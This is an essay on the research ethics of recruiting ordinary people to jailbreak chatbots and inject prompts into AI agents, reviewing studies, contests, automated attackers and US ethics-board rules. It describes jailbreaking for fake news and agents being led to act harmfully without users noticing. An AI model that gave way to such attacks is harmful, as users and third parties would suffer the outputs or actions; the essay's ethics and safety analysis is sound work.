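# The Research Ethics of Recruiting Ordinary People to Attack AI Safeguards

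## What the studies ask people to do

Companies that build AI chatbots use safeguards to stop them from doing things like writing malware or explaining how to make a bomb. A *safeguard* is any training, filter or rule that makes an AI system refuse or block certain outputs or actions. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the system to produce what its safeguards should have prevented. The term comes from software security, where it means getting around a manufacturer's restrictions on a device. Chatbot safeguards sometimes fail, partly because developers train models both to satisfy users and to refuse some of their requests, and these goals can conflict, as *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) points out.

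*Red-teaming* is attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The US military coined the term for exercises in which some of its own forces played the enemy, called red because the enemy during the Cold War was the Soviet Union. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice from the military into computer security and then into AI, where it now includes provoking a model into giving hateful, pornographic or wrong answers. Specialists do much of this work, but anyone who can type can try it, because chatbots take ordinary language as input. Both universities and companies have recruited people with no professional training in security or in testing AI systems, whom this report calls *ordinary participants*.

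Studies with ordinary participants raise the usual ethical questions about whether people agreed freely and how taking part might affect them. Participants also spend the session practising something that could hurt people outside the study, which is an unusual concern for research on people.

### An experiment with fake news

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, asked 92 people to get ChatGPT to write a believable fake news story. The task resembled a real case from 2023, when Chinese police arrested a man who had allegedly used ChatGPT to make up news, the first known arrest of its kind. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2024 USENIX Security Symposium.

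The team recruited participants through social media and word of mouth. Before the experiment, it asked them for their gender, their age group and an estimate, from 1 to 10, of how much they knew about jailbreaking. Fifty were men and 42 were women. Fifty-nine were between 18 and 25, and nobody was over 45. All of them had used ChatGPT before. The team balanced the sample so that half were "novices", who had rated themselves 1 to 5, and half were "experts", who had rated themselves 6 to 10. It then split each half again. Some participants had to write their prompts for attacking ChatGPT alone, while others could ask ChatGPT itself for help. This 2×2 factorial design combined two levels of prior knowledge with the presence or absence of AI help, giving four groups of 23 people.

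The researchers first explained jailbreaking and jailbreak prompts to the participants but showed them no examples, because they wanted to find out what people would come up with on their own. The target was GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT's widely available version at the time. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked, in any form, without talking to each other. To collect more data, the researchers set no mark of success and let people stop whenever they wanted. With the participants' agreement, the researchers recorded every prompt and response anonymously. At the end, each participant could fill in an open-ended survey, and each received a $15 gift card.

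Human annotators then graded the responses, from outright refusal up to a detailed answer. The researchers scored each participant by their best response and by their total over all attempts.

The data support the claim that inexperienced people could succeed, which is a bit weaker than the headline result that people often succeeded whatever their expertise. Self-rated experts got detailed answers more often and were more likely to succeed several times, while some novices failed at every attempt. Most novices (39 of 46) tried simply asking for the fake story, which never worked. But some inexperienced people succeeded in ways the researchers had not seen in the 448 jailbreak prompts they had already collected from online forums. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.116). Yu and colleagues take this to mean that people didn't need the help, but with 46 people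 in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The team gave 766 of the participants' failed attempts to an automated system that kept rewriting prompts to try to make them work. It succeeded with 729 of them, so even a novice who never got past a refusal may have contributed to a working attack.

In the survey, 33 of the 92 participants said they were astonished that a seemingly secure system would fail like this, and eight said they trusted it less. Fifty-three called urgently for stronger security measures and regulation. Some participants evidently kept thinking about the problem as attackers, since the survey answers also contained two new ideas for jailbreaks. The researchers tried both, and neither worked well.

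These results are out of date as a measure of chatbots, since developers replaced GPT-3.5 long ago. In August 2026 the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreak (one that works more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse) in the latest Claude and GPT models, though it did find some in other companies' models. A model without a universal jailbreak can still give way to a particular attempt, so an amateur might succeed today, but nobody should assume so because novices succeeded in 2024. The experimental set-up has dated much less than the results, since a researcher could repeat it with a newer model and a more harmful request.

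According to the one-paragraph ethics statement, an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on people at a US institution, approved the experiments and surveys. The researchers gave every participant a content warning beforehand and let them withdraw at any stage. They also disclosed the jailbreak prompts to the developers and offered to work with them on the problem.

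Yu and colleagues don't mention a debriefing in their ethics statement or their account of the experiment. A debriefing would have meant telling participants after the study what it was for and offering help to anyone who wanted it. They also don't mention asking people to delete what ChatGPT had written or to keep a working jailbreak to themselves. The IRB's protocol may have covered these things, and the paper may just have had no room for them. Any omission probably mattered little in this case, because anyone can write a fake news story by hand and hundreds of jailbreaks were already on public forums. But the stakes were low because of the choice of task, and nothing in the reported procedure would have kept them low with a different one.

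### Who else recruits attackers

A university experiment of this kind is small, has a fixed task and goes through an ethics board. In Yu and colleagues' study, the labels "novice" and "expert" don't clearly show who was an ordinary participant, because they reflected people's ratings of their own jailbreaking knowledge. Somebody who has read a lot of forum posts could honestly give themselves a 7 without any professional training. Yu and colleagues note that few participants rated themselves 8 or above, so most of the "experts" were probably ordinary participants too, though the paper doesn't give occupations that would confirm this.

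Paid crowdwork, in which a company gives small online tasks to many people at once, involves more participants and looser instructions. Gillespie and colleagues describe an early case at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which recruited several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". The same workers also judged how harmful the answers were. Nearly everyone in such a project is an ordinary participant, because the company recruits without asking for expertise. The fake-news participants knew what kind of text they were trying to get, but a crowdworker told to bring out any sort of bad behaviour might end up reading almost anything.

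People sign themselves up for public competitions. At DEF CON 2023, a large hacking conference, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked the biggest language models available. Many had relevant skills, but the organisers had lowered the technical barriers enough for people who couldn't program to take part. According to Gillespie and colleagues, some of the volunteers were children.

Later competitions have offered money and moved online. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Participants competed for a share of $40,000 by trying to make AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) do something harmful without the user noticing. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts, or about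 585 each, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts.

It's hard to say how many of the 464 were ordinary participants. Dziemian and colleagues say that entry was open to people with varying levels of experience, and that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. They found five main families of near-identical attacks that worked across several models, and in four of those a single person had supplied every attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest on the same platform that was aimed at security researchers. Beginners do enter such contests, but the format doesn't depend on them. The format has also become routine. Gray Swan held its contest six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and a three-week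 public challenge with large prizes followed.

Companies arrange much red-teaming privately, outside universities and public leaderboards. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) lists the people involved as contracted experts, permanent employees, volunteers, crowd workers and end users. Most of the experts are not ordinary participants. OpenAI, for instance, brought in more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, mainly from cybersecurity and from "trust and safety", the work of keeping abuse off online platforms. The ordinary participants in company work are more likely to be staff at outside data-work vendors, often overseas. Gillespie and colleagues see companies increasingly shifting red-teaming to these vendors. Employees from other parts of a company who are asked to help with testing may also count as ordinary participants, and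 although their jobs are secure, they may not be in a position to refuse.

Trials of *uplift* ask participants to use an AI system to attempt a task that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, or a safe stand-in for one, rather than to attack the system's safeguards. Uplift is how much more a person can do with some help than without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant laboratory techniques, paid them by the hour, and obtained IRB approval and every participant's written consent. The models in the trial ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous content, so participants did not have to get past them.

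"Novice" in these trials means a novice in biology, who may not be an ordinary participant in other respects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy and 47 with a background in science or engineering. All described themselves as biology novices. Some already had experience with evaluating language models and with prompt engineering (wording inputs to get better results), so they may have known quite a lot about handling a chatbot.

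### The Belmont and Menlo principles

*The Belmont Report* underlies most American rules on research with people. A national commission completed it in 1979 after decades of abuse, including the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from Black men with syphilis to observe how the disease progressed. A federal regulation, the Common Rule, later put the report's approach into law. The commission defined research as work meant to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and held that any activity with an element of research should be reviewed. By that standard, a company that publishes what its crowdworkers found should explain why if no board reviewed the project, though the commission had medicine and behavioural science in mind.

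Respect for persons, one of the Belmont Report's three principles, means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. In practice, it requires informed consent. The fake-news experiment did fairly well here because it gave participants an explanation and a warning and left them free to stop.

Beneficence is an obligation to do no harm, maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms. The experiment exposed participants to little that was more harmful than an invented news story, and the developers learned of a weakness they could try to fix.

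Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits, and the commission warned in particular against choosing subjects because they are easy to reach. Recruiting through social media and word of mouth does this. The objection is minor when the burden is this light, but it would be more serious for crowdwork that pays poor people to read vile text all day.

Computer security fits this scheme awkwardly because an experiment on a machine can harm people the researcher never meets. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) therefore adapted the three principles to research on information and communication technology. It also added a fourth, respect for law and public interest, under which researchers should check the relevant law, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do. The team behind the fake-news experiment was open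 about its methods and told the developers what it had found. Its ethics statement does not mention asking OpenAI first, although the team understood that the request it gave participants violated OpenAI's policies.

The bigger change is in which people an ethics review considers. An ethics board traditionally starts by asking whether a study has human subjects. Dittrich and colleagues would instead ask whether the study could harm anyone, subject or not. They want researchers to list everyone with a stake in the work, including criminals who might read the published results. For the fake-news experiment, that list would include anyone who might have come across one of the stories if a participant had posted it.

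Their list has separate entries for human subjects and for malicious actors. That makes sense for most security research, where the subjects are typically users or victims, not criminals. The two are harder to separate in jailbreak studies. The researchers had a duty to protect each of the 92 participants as a subject, but each participant had also just spent a session trying to misuse ChatGPT, as instructed, and had learned whether they could do it.

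## Whether human participants are needed

Anyone who wants to recruit ordinary people to attack a chatbot should be able to explain why a machine couldn't do it instead. The Belmont Report tells reviewers to limit risks to those the research objective requires, and to ask "whether it is in fact necessary to use human subjects at all". The condition that follows, *scientific need*, is that researchers may put participants at risk only if the knowledge matters and there is no safer way to get it.

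The greater the risk to participants, the stronger the case for using them must be. Where they could be seriously harmed, the Belmont Report says review committees should be "extraordinarily insistent" on a justification. So a study that asks people to extract a rude limerick needs much less justification than one that asks for a bomb recipe. The commission also counted the loss of useful knowledge as a drawback of rejecting a good study.

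Whether a study meets the condition depends on whether the researcher wants to know how weak a safeguard is or how ordinary people behave when they try to defeat it. These questions are easy to confuse because one session can produce evidence on both. The fake-news experiment, for example, exposed a weak safeguard and recorded what novices tried first. But measuring a safeguard only requires attacks, and a program can supply those if it writes them as well as people do. A researcher needs human participants to learn what people try, when they give up, and whether they recognise a harmful answer.

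### How weak a safeguard is

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that people were still much better than software at attacking models with added defences. The study compared people with six automated attacks on 240 harmful requests, and counted the software as successful whenever any of the six attacks worked. People still succeeded more often, by about 20 to 65 percentage points on the three defences that allowed a direct comparison. One defence looked stronger than a rival under automated attack but failed more often against people, so the automated results were also a poor guide to which defence was best.

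That study's attackers, however, were experienced professionals, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release, so it did not show that ordinary people outperform automated attacks. The professionals could also hold a conversation with the model, while the automated attacks were limited to a single message. Li and colleagues urge caution about the comparison for reasons like this.

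Automated attacks have since overtaken human ones. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants on 30 challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) reports a much bigger gap, using a model trained to attack other models. On scenarios from the Gray Swan contest on AI agents, the model succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants.

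OpenAI doesn't share GPT-Red, so a university couldn't use it in place of volunteers. But in *GPT-Red*, the technical paper behind the announcement, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) also tested GPT-5.5, a production model without that training, which roughly matched the human contestants with a single attack per scenario. This result matters more for ethics boards than the 84% because it suggests that a researcher may be able to get contest-level attacks from a general-purpose model.

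There are reasons not to read too much into these figures. Attacking an agent is a different task from getting a chatbot to write something forbidden. The scenarios were also fixed in advance, and Wallace and colleagues note that people may find kinds of attack or whole scenarios that GPT-Red would not consider. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns more generally that open contests mix highly skilled people with beginners, so the average understates what a good human attacker can do, while automated methods often make far more attempts. That warning matters for a developer worried about the most capable attackers, but it does little to justify recruiting amateurs, who lower the average.

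Researchers still pay for human attackers. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested a defence for AI agents using seven experts, who spent 144 hours attacking it at a cost of about $20,000. Of the 2,894 attack strategies they submitted, 386 worked against at least one model. The study also used automated attackers, and OpenAI plans to continue human red-teaming alongside GPT-Red. Using both makes sense if each finds things the other misses. But the study's human attackers were specialists, and a researcher who recruits novices in 2026 just to demonstrate that a safeguard has holes will struggle to show scientific need.

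### Whether a simulation can stand in for people

If software can produce the attacks, perhaps it can also imitate the attackers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of how well it can do this. The team reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 that used people and 190 that were automated, and found that the instructions ranged from a single line to hundreds of words with rules and definitions. They suspected that these differences affect the results, much as the wording of a question can change people's answers in psychology experiments.

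To find out, the team took five real sets of instructions written for people, including those Anthropic gave its crowdworkers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. The same model then wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the team ran each one against five target models. This produced 22,500 simulated attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model graded the responses.

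Instructions did affect how often attacks succeeded. The success rate was 21.7% when the instructions included examples of harm and 14.4% when they didn't. Definitions of harm were associated with a lower rate (15.1%, compared with 18.7% without them). Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model. So an exercise may find few harms of some kind just because its instructions emphasized other kinds.

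It's tempting to treat these as findings about human red-teamers, because human red-teamers once worked from the same instructions. I.e. one might conclude that giving crowdworkers examples would make them more successful. The experiment can't establish this, for several reasons:

- The model's first attempts mostly failed, so the team ran them through an automated procedure that kept improving them. The success rates reflect that procedure as well as the instructions, and crowdworkers don't have one.
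- One model wrote all the attacks in the main experiment. A hundred attacks from one model tell you very little about how a hundred people would differ from each other.
- The simulations held expertise and time limits fixed, and payment didn't apply at all. In the human exercises the team reviewed, pay ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for experts.
- The examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, so some other difference between those five could explain their apparent effects. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which would make the finding uncertain even for machines.

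The team repeated the work with a more advanced model and saw the same main patterns. That makes the findings about models more believable, but it provides no evidence about how people behave. A person might get bored, feel uneasy about the request, or stop after one refusal because the pay is the same either way, and a study of behaviour is supposed to measure those reactions.

Feffer and colleagues write in their ethics statement that simulations are no substitute for research with human participants, and that they hope to motivate such research. Their experiment provides hypotheses and a cheap way to discard bad study designs before anyone recruits a participant. To replace people with a simulation, someone would first have to show that it predicts what people do, which would take at least one study with people in it. Researchers could run that study on a mild task and then use the simulation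 for nastier ones, but this would only work if people approach nasty tasks in the same way as mild ones, which they probably don't.

Simulations also carry risks. Feffer and colleagues had no participants, but they read stories of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the output, and some of the responses contained usable dangerous information. Exposing a few researchers who chose the topic and know roughly what to expect is still better than exposing dozens of recruits to the same material.

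### The case for keeping people

The most persuasive argument for human participants is that they notice harms nobody thought to look for. A good example is the Bias-a-Thon, a three-week contest at Penn State University in autumn 2023. Anyone at the university could try to get a publicly available AI tool to produce biased output, with prizes from $250 to $1,000. *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2024) reports that 52 people took part and submitted 75 valid prompts. The researchers later interviewed nine of them, with IRB approval granted about six months after the contest ended.

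The winning entry showed that models favored conventional good looks, judging a person with clear skin more trustworthy than one with acne. Another entrant objected that a model would choose to hire a language model over a student. Red-teaming based on a standard list of protected groups would probably have missed both. Knowledge from people's own lives also helped. One interviewee used a master's degree in religious studies to spot one-sided answers. A Korean exercise recruited people with experience of the stereotypes it was testing for, which an automated grader lacks.

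Professional testing also reveals unexpected behavior. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that red teamers testing GPT-4o's speech feature found cases where the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting Participatory AI Auditing of Generative AI Systems* argues that expert auditors can't realistically anticipate every instance of bias, so everyday users should help.

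Another argument for using human participants is realism. Amulya Yadav, who organised the Bias-a-Thon, points out that much research on bias relies on technical attacks that the average user would never attempt, whereas the contestants mostly asked plain questions. Penn State's article about the study makes a stronger claim in its headline, *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*.

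The evidence for that headline is weaker than it sounds. Guo and colleagues retested 66 of the prompts on nine models and counted 53 as reproducible, but their standard was lenient. A prompt that made the model choose between two options passed if any one of the nine models favoured either option by more than 40 percentage points (71 to 29, for example). Other prompts passed if any of the nine gave a biased answer even once. The published version of the study, *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (2025), based its comparison with experts on strategies in the existing literature, which is weaker evidence than a trial with experts and amateurs doing the same task. The entrants also all came from one university, and the interviewees included people from informatics and computer science. The contest does show that people outside AI testing can find real biases, but it leaves open whether they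 are as good at it as experts.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that anyone needs to recruit amateur attackers, because noticing a harm is a different task from breaking a safeguard. Researchers could ask ordinary people which harms worry them, have a machine try to produce those harms, and then show people only the borderline results. Feffer and colleagues' findings fit this approach quite well. If instructions largely determine which harms participants find, lay knowledge may be most useful to whoever writes the instructions. The voice example is evidence for bringing in new testers of any kind more than for bringing in amateurs. People competing for a $1,000 prize also aren't average users. Records of real conversations are more realistic, but they rarely show who the user was or what they were thinking, and using them can raise consent problems too.

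I think the sceptic is mostly right about finding harms. GPT-Red did discover a class of attack that was new to its developers, so automated systems can find new attacks too, but somebody still had to define success for it. People are better suited to making that judgement than to producing thousands of attempts. This also applies to the democratic argument for involving the public, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Experimental Publics* traces through debates about red-teaming. People have more of a say when they help decide what counts as harm than when they are paid to type attacks.

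None of this helps a researcher who wants to know how ordinary people behave, and that question is more complicated now that amateurs can ask a capable AI system for help. Yu and colleagues saw no clear benefit from such help, but they used a 2023-era model. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared 20 matched pairs of participants in penetration testing, in which people attack a computer network with permission to find its weaknesses. One person in each pair could use a language model. Those with the model found weaknesses in an average of 5.70 machines or other assets, against 2.55 for those without it. Thirteen of the 20 people with the model got into the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. People with the model also tended to get further than an autonomous AI agent.

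The same pattern may not hold for jailbreaking a chatbot, which is different from breaking into a network. But if it does, testing people alone and machines alone would both underestimate what a novice with an AI assistant can do. There would then be a good case that studying the two together is scientifically necessary, provided the study's designers chose the least harmful target that could still answer the question. For instance, they might ask participants to extract a harmless secret instead of dangerous instructions. The drawback is that people may try harder, or give up sooner, when they are asking for something dangerous.

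## Minimal risk and what an ethics board may weigh

Once a researcher can show that a study needs human attackers, an ethics board has to decide whether to allow it. American boards follow the Common Rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). They must decide whether the project is research, whether it involves human subjects, whether it is exempt, whether the risk is minimal, and whether any risks are reasonable given what the study could teach. Nearly all of these questions concern the participant, so they work well for a task that might upset the participant but badly for one that is only boring to do but endangers someone else.

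### Research and human subjects

Like the Belmont Report, the Common Rule defines research by its aim of contributing to generalisable knowledge. Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond Fair Pay*, a paper on the ethics of crowdwork in language technology, that a project can therefore be research even if nobody publishes it. A university team that wants to know how novices attack chatbots is doing research from the first session. A company that hires people to find faults in one product before its launch may not be, because it only wants to fix that product.

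The difference shrinks when the company turns those attacks into a benchmark or a method for testing other models. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which used to advise the US health department on these rules, addressed a similar problem in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). It accepted that checking an algorithm isn't research if the algorithm will only run on its original dataset. If the developers meant to apply the algorithm more widely, the committee wanted it to get the same oversight as a new diagnostic test.

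A human subject is "a living individual about whom an investigator" obtains information through interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains or uses. The fake-news experiment clearly had human subjects, because the team asked people how much they knew about jailbreaking and compared their results. A team that recruited amateurs, kept only their prompts and asked nothing about them could argue that it had collected information about ChatGPT, not about people. Researchers in language technology have often reasoned this way about crowdworkers, and one university course taught students that paid labelling wasn't an experiment with human subjects.

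Shmueli and colleagues consider this a grey area. What people write can reveal their mood, politics or background, and crowdwork platforms automatically record how long each task took. Amazon Mechanical Turk, the most common platform in the papers they surveyed, gives each worker a permanent ID linked to a name and a bank account, so a researcher who stores the ID holds identifiable private information. SACHRP thought the Common Rule's drafters never meant boards to ask whether identifiable data were really "about" the person.

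Under this definition, the participants in jailbreak studies whose recruitment is hardest to justify can get the least protection. Research on how ordinary people behave has the best reason to recruit them, and it certainly has human subjects. If a team uses amateurs only as a source of attacks, which software could probably supply, a board may decide that there are no human subjects to protect, even though the participants sit through the same session.

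### The exemption for benign interventions

Research with human subjects can still be exempt from most of the Common Rule. The exemption most likely to fit a jailbreak study covers "benign behavioral interventions", and it has several conditions:

- The subjects are adults and agree in advance to take part.
- The information comes from their spoken or written responses, including anything they type into a computer, or from recordings.
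- The records don't readily identify anyone, or disclosure couldn't expose the subjects to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. Failing both, the board must check the privacy arrangements in a limited review.
- The intervention is "brief in duration, harmless, painless, not physically invasive" and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect on the subjects.
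- The researcher has "no reason to think the subjects will find the interventions offensive or embarrassing".
- The study doesn't deceive people about its purpose, unless they have agreed beforehand to be misled.

The regulation's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles in a noisy room and dividing a small sum of money with a stranger. Spending an hour trying to talk a chatbot into writing a silly story would fit well with these. A contest that admits children, as DEF CON did in 2023, could not use this exemption.

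The exemption requires a task to be "harmless" without specifying to whom, whereas the condition about lasting effects mentions the subjects. A board could therefore refuse the exemption to a task that might hurt outsiders. A researcher could reply that the other conditions all concern the subjects' welfare, so "harmless" must mean harmless to them. Both readings are plausible, so a cautious board can insist on a proper review.

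Researchers can't declare their own work exempt. Shmueli and colleagues stress that the decision belongs to the IRB or to an official the institution names. This is especially sensible for jailbreak studies, because someone who reads hostile chatbot output all day is a poor judge of what a newcomer will find offensive.

### "Daily life" as a baseline

A study poses minimal risk if the harm or discomfort it might cause is no more likely or severe than that "ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological examinations. A board may approve a riskier study, but the level of risk affects how closely the study is reviewed. If a minimal-risk study falls into a category on an official list, the board's chair or one experienced member can approve it, though only the full board can reject it. Other non-exempt studies need a majority vote at a meeting that includes at least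 one non-scientist.

A minimal-risk baseline that rises whenever an intrusive practice becomes common doesn't offer much protection against that practice. Many people now use chatbots every day, so a researcher might argue that an hour with a chatbot is daily life by definition. The researcher could cite SACHRP as a precedent, since it expected AI research on people's existing data to count as minimal risk because the collection and use of data had become "a ubiquitous reality of everyday life". In the same document, though, the committee complained that much AI research followed the rules without adequately protecting participants.

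The bigger problem is that the researcher compares activities, when the regulation calls for a comparison of harms. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter rarely sees anything vile, partly because safeguards block it. A participant in a jailbreak study is trying to get past those safeguards, so the familiarity of the software gives a board almost no indication of what will appear on the screen.

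The amount of exposure also matters. Watching the news is an ordinary activity, yet people who annotated broadcast news for the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies language data to researchers, reported intense irritation and nightmares about the task. Shmueli and colleagues cite the case as evidence that labelling work can hurt people. A participant who normally meets one insult a day online and produces 50 in an hour is exposed to far more than in daily life, even if each insult is of a familiar kind.

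The regulation also doesn't specify whose daily life sets the standard. If it is the participants' own, researchers are allowed to show the most abuse to people who already receive the most, which would be perverse. The ordinary life of the general population is a better baseline, and a board can then ask what the task is likely to produce. The simulations by Feffer and colleagues suggest an easy way to find out. Researchers could have a model attempt the task first and give the board a sample of the output.

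For studies that aren't exempt, the board must also find that the researchers have minimised risks to subjects, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the possible benefits to them and "the importance of the knowledge" the study is likely to produce. It checks that the researchers will select subjects fairly, obtain their informed consent and protect their privacy. People who are vulnerable to pressure, such as children or the economically disadvantaged, need additional safeguards, but on a crowdwork platform it can be hard to know whether any of them are taking part.

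### Four versions of one experiment

Suppose a university recruits 90 adults to attack a chatbot for up to an hour each. The researchers study how participants behave, keep no names, pay a small fixed sum and let anyone stop at any time. The study design stays the same, and only what participants try to obtain changes.

| What participants try to obtain | Exempt? | Minimal risk to participants? | What the decision depends on |
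|---|---|---|---|
| A fake news story | Probably | Yes | Very little |
| Insults about their own ethnic or religious group | No | Possibly | How much they read, and why it has to be them |
| Instructions for making a weapon | Arguably | Probably | Whether the board may consider people outside the study |
| A harmful action by an AI agent connected to real accounts | No | No | Whether dummy accounts would do |

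The insults version loses the exemption because the researcher has reason to expect that participants will be offended. The study might still be minimal risk if the session is short. Fairness is the harder issue, because the whole burden falls on members of a group that already gets insulted. That can be justified, as in the Korean red-teaming exercise whose participants knew the stereotypes from experience, but not when a team just wants to measure a refusal rate. A board could reasonably ask for a cap on the number of insults each person reads. It should also forbid any bonus for success, which would pay people to continue after they wanted to stop.

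A board that applied the approval criteria literally could find the weapons version easier to approve than the insults, although the weapons version is plainly more dangerous. Most people would find technical instructions dull, and reading them for an hour isn't painful or embarrassing. Participants do run some legal and reputational risk, because a chatbot company keeps its own records of who asked for what, and the researchers can't anonymise those. The researchers can avoid this by supplying the accounts, which leaves hardly any risk to subjects to weigh against knowledge that might be important. The board could ask whether a harmless secret would serve instead of a weapon, but the criteria only require it to remove unnecessary risk to *subjects*.

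The agent version differs because the chatbot can act. An agent with access to a participant's email or bank account might delete messages, send something appalling to an employer or spend money. These are not ordinary risks of an hour's online game. If the researchers save emails from the participant's contacts, those contacts might become human subjects without ever having heard of the study, since the definition includes people whose identifiable private information a researcher obtains. Dummy accounts with invented contacts remove nearly all of these risks, making the agent version about as risky as the fake-news version. It's hard to think of a scientific question about novices that would justify using real accounts.

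### The clause on long-range effects

One sentence in the regulation seems to settle the weapons case. Under section 46.111(a)(2), a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. The clause is still in force, and the Justice Department's version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, was current to July 2026.

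A jailbreak study can endanger outsiders in two ways. Participants may learn to do something they couldn't do before, and readers may learn a working jailbreak from the published paper. An IRB should disregard both risks if the clause covers them.

Several experts on the regulation read it broadly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2007), in *Third-Party Risks in Research*, separates "process-related" risks, which come from carrying out a study, from "outcome-related" risks, which come from its findings. He concludes that boards should consider only process-related risks to participants, and may ignore all risks from the findings, even those to participants. Elisa Hurley, writing as head of the research-ethics association PRIM&R in *AI and the "downstream" risks of research* (2022), takes the clause to exclude "unscrupulous or careless uses of AI tools". She regrets this but thinks the regulation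 is clear. On this reading, a criminal who copies a published jailbreak and a participant who repeats a jailbreak at home are both applying knowledge gained in the research.

A decent argument for keeping boards out of such matters is that if they could reject studies for their social consequences, they would sometimes do so for political reasons. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research on human exposure* cites the clause in a discussion of reviewers with a stake in the results, such as a public health agency reviewing a study that might oblige it to act. A reader commenting on Hurley's follow-up PRIM&R essay, *Taking seriously the downstream risks of research*, recalled a meeting where it became clear that some IRB staff would see research supporting gun control as harmful.

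But this argument also shows why the clause may not cover the risk from a newly trained attacker. A board that worries about what participants will do with a working jailbreak isn't suppressing an unwelcome finding. The wording also supports this narrower reading, because the knowledge mentioned earlier in the same provision is what the study can be expected to contribute to science, while a participant's new skill is a by-product of the procedure. The skill resembles Hausman's example of a process-related risk, an infection that a volunteer in a vaccine trial carries home. He describes such risks as independent of a study's findings, and a participant could misuse the skill whatever the study found. A participant could also try the jailbreak again the same evening, which would not be a long-range effect.

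The narrow reading is less convincing for published jailbreaks, because a working prompt is itself a finding and the harm comes from applying it. The best reply is that a reader can copy a prompt within minutes, so the effect isn't long-range even if the rest of the clause fits. A board could perhaps act on that argument when a paper would print a prompt that still works. It would have a much weaker case for objecting to a general finding, such as that novices often succeed. Journals and conferences have their own ethics rules, which are better suited to deciding what to print.

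The same reader argues that boards could also get around the clause by counting the harm as part of the knowledge, since they must judge the importance of the knowledge anyway and for some studies that importance is negative. Hausman had already explained that this doesn't work because the regulation refers to the knowledge's importance, not its benefits, and dangerous knowledge can be very important.

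As SACHRP complained, the result is lopsided because boards may count benefits to everyone but not risks to everyone. In a jailbreak study, a board can count the benefit of safer chatbots for millions of users while leaving out the harm a new jailbreak might do to other people. Hurley wonders whether to delete the clause. A narrower fix would be official guidance that the clause does not cover what participants learn from the procedure.

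### People outside the study

Even if the clause doesn't apply, the approval criteria refer only to risks to subjects. A board therefore needs some other basis for protecting *third parties*, people who aren't participants but may be harmed by the study or its results. The most direct support is SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (March 2022), which recommends that IRBs identify such risks and try to minimise them.

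To keep the job manageable, the committee suggested that boards ignore risks below those of daily life, and assess the rest by how likely, serious and foreseeable the harm is and by its *causal proximity*, meaning how directly it follows from the research. If a volunteer infected in a study infects a relative, that harm is close to the research, but if the relative then reacts badly to an unusual drug, the reaction is remote. The committee treated long-range effects the same way. A board reviewing a study of aggression among the brothers of young offenders should consider whether the study might directly stigmatise their families, but not whether politicians might later send such families to boot camps.

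By this test, a malicious email that an agent sends to a participant's colleague is an easy case, because the harm follows immediately from the assigned task. A participant who later uses a jailbreak to hurt someone is harder to classify, because the harm depends on the participant's own decision. The committee treated a similar risk in HIV prevention trials as a matter for the board, even though it also depends on what volunteers choose to do. Volunteers in these trials sometimes overestimate how well the treatment protects them and take more sexual risks, which endangers their partners. The committee suggested counselling them about this. Researchers in a jailbreak study can take similar precautions with participants, all of whom they meet, but not with strangers who read the paper. They can choose a harmless target, ask participants to delete what they obtained, and explain why they shouldn't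 reuse it.

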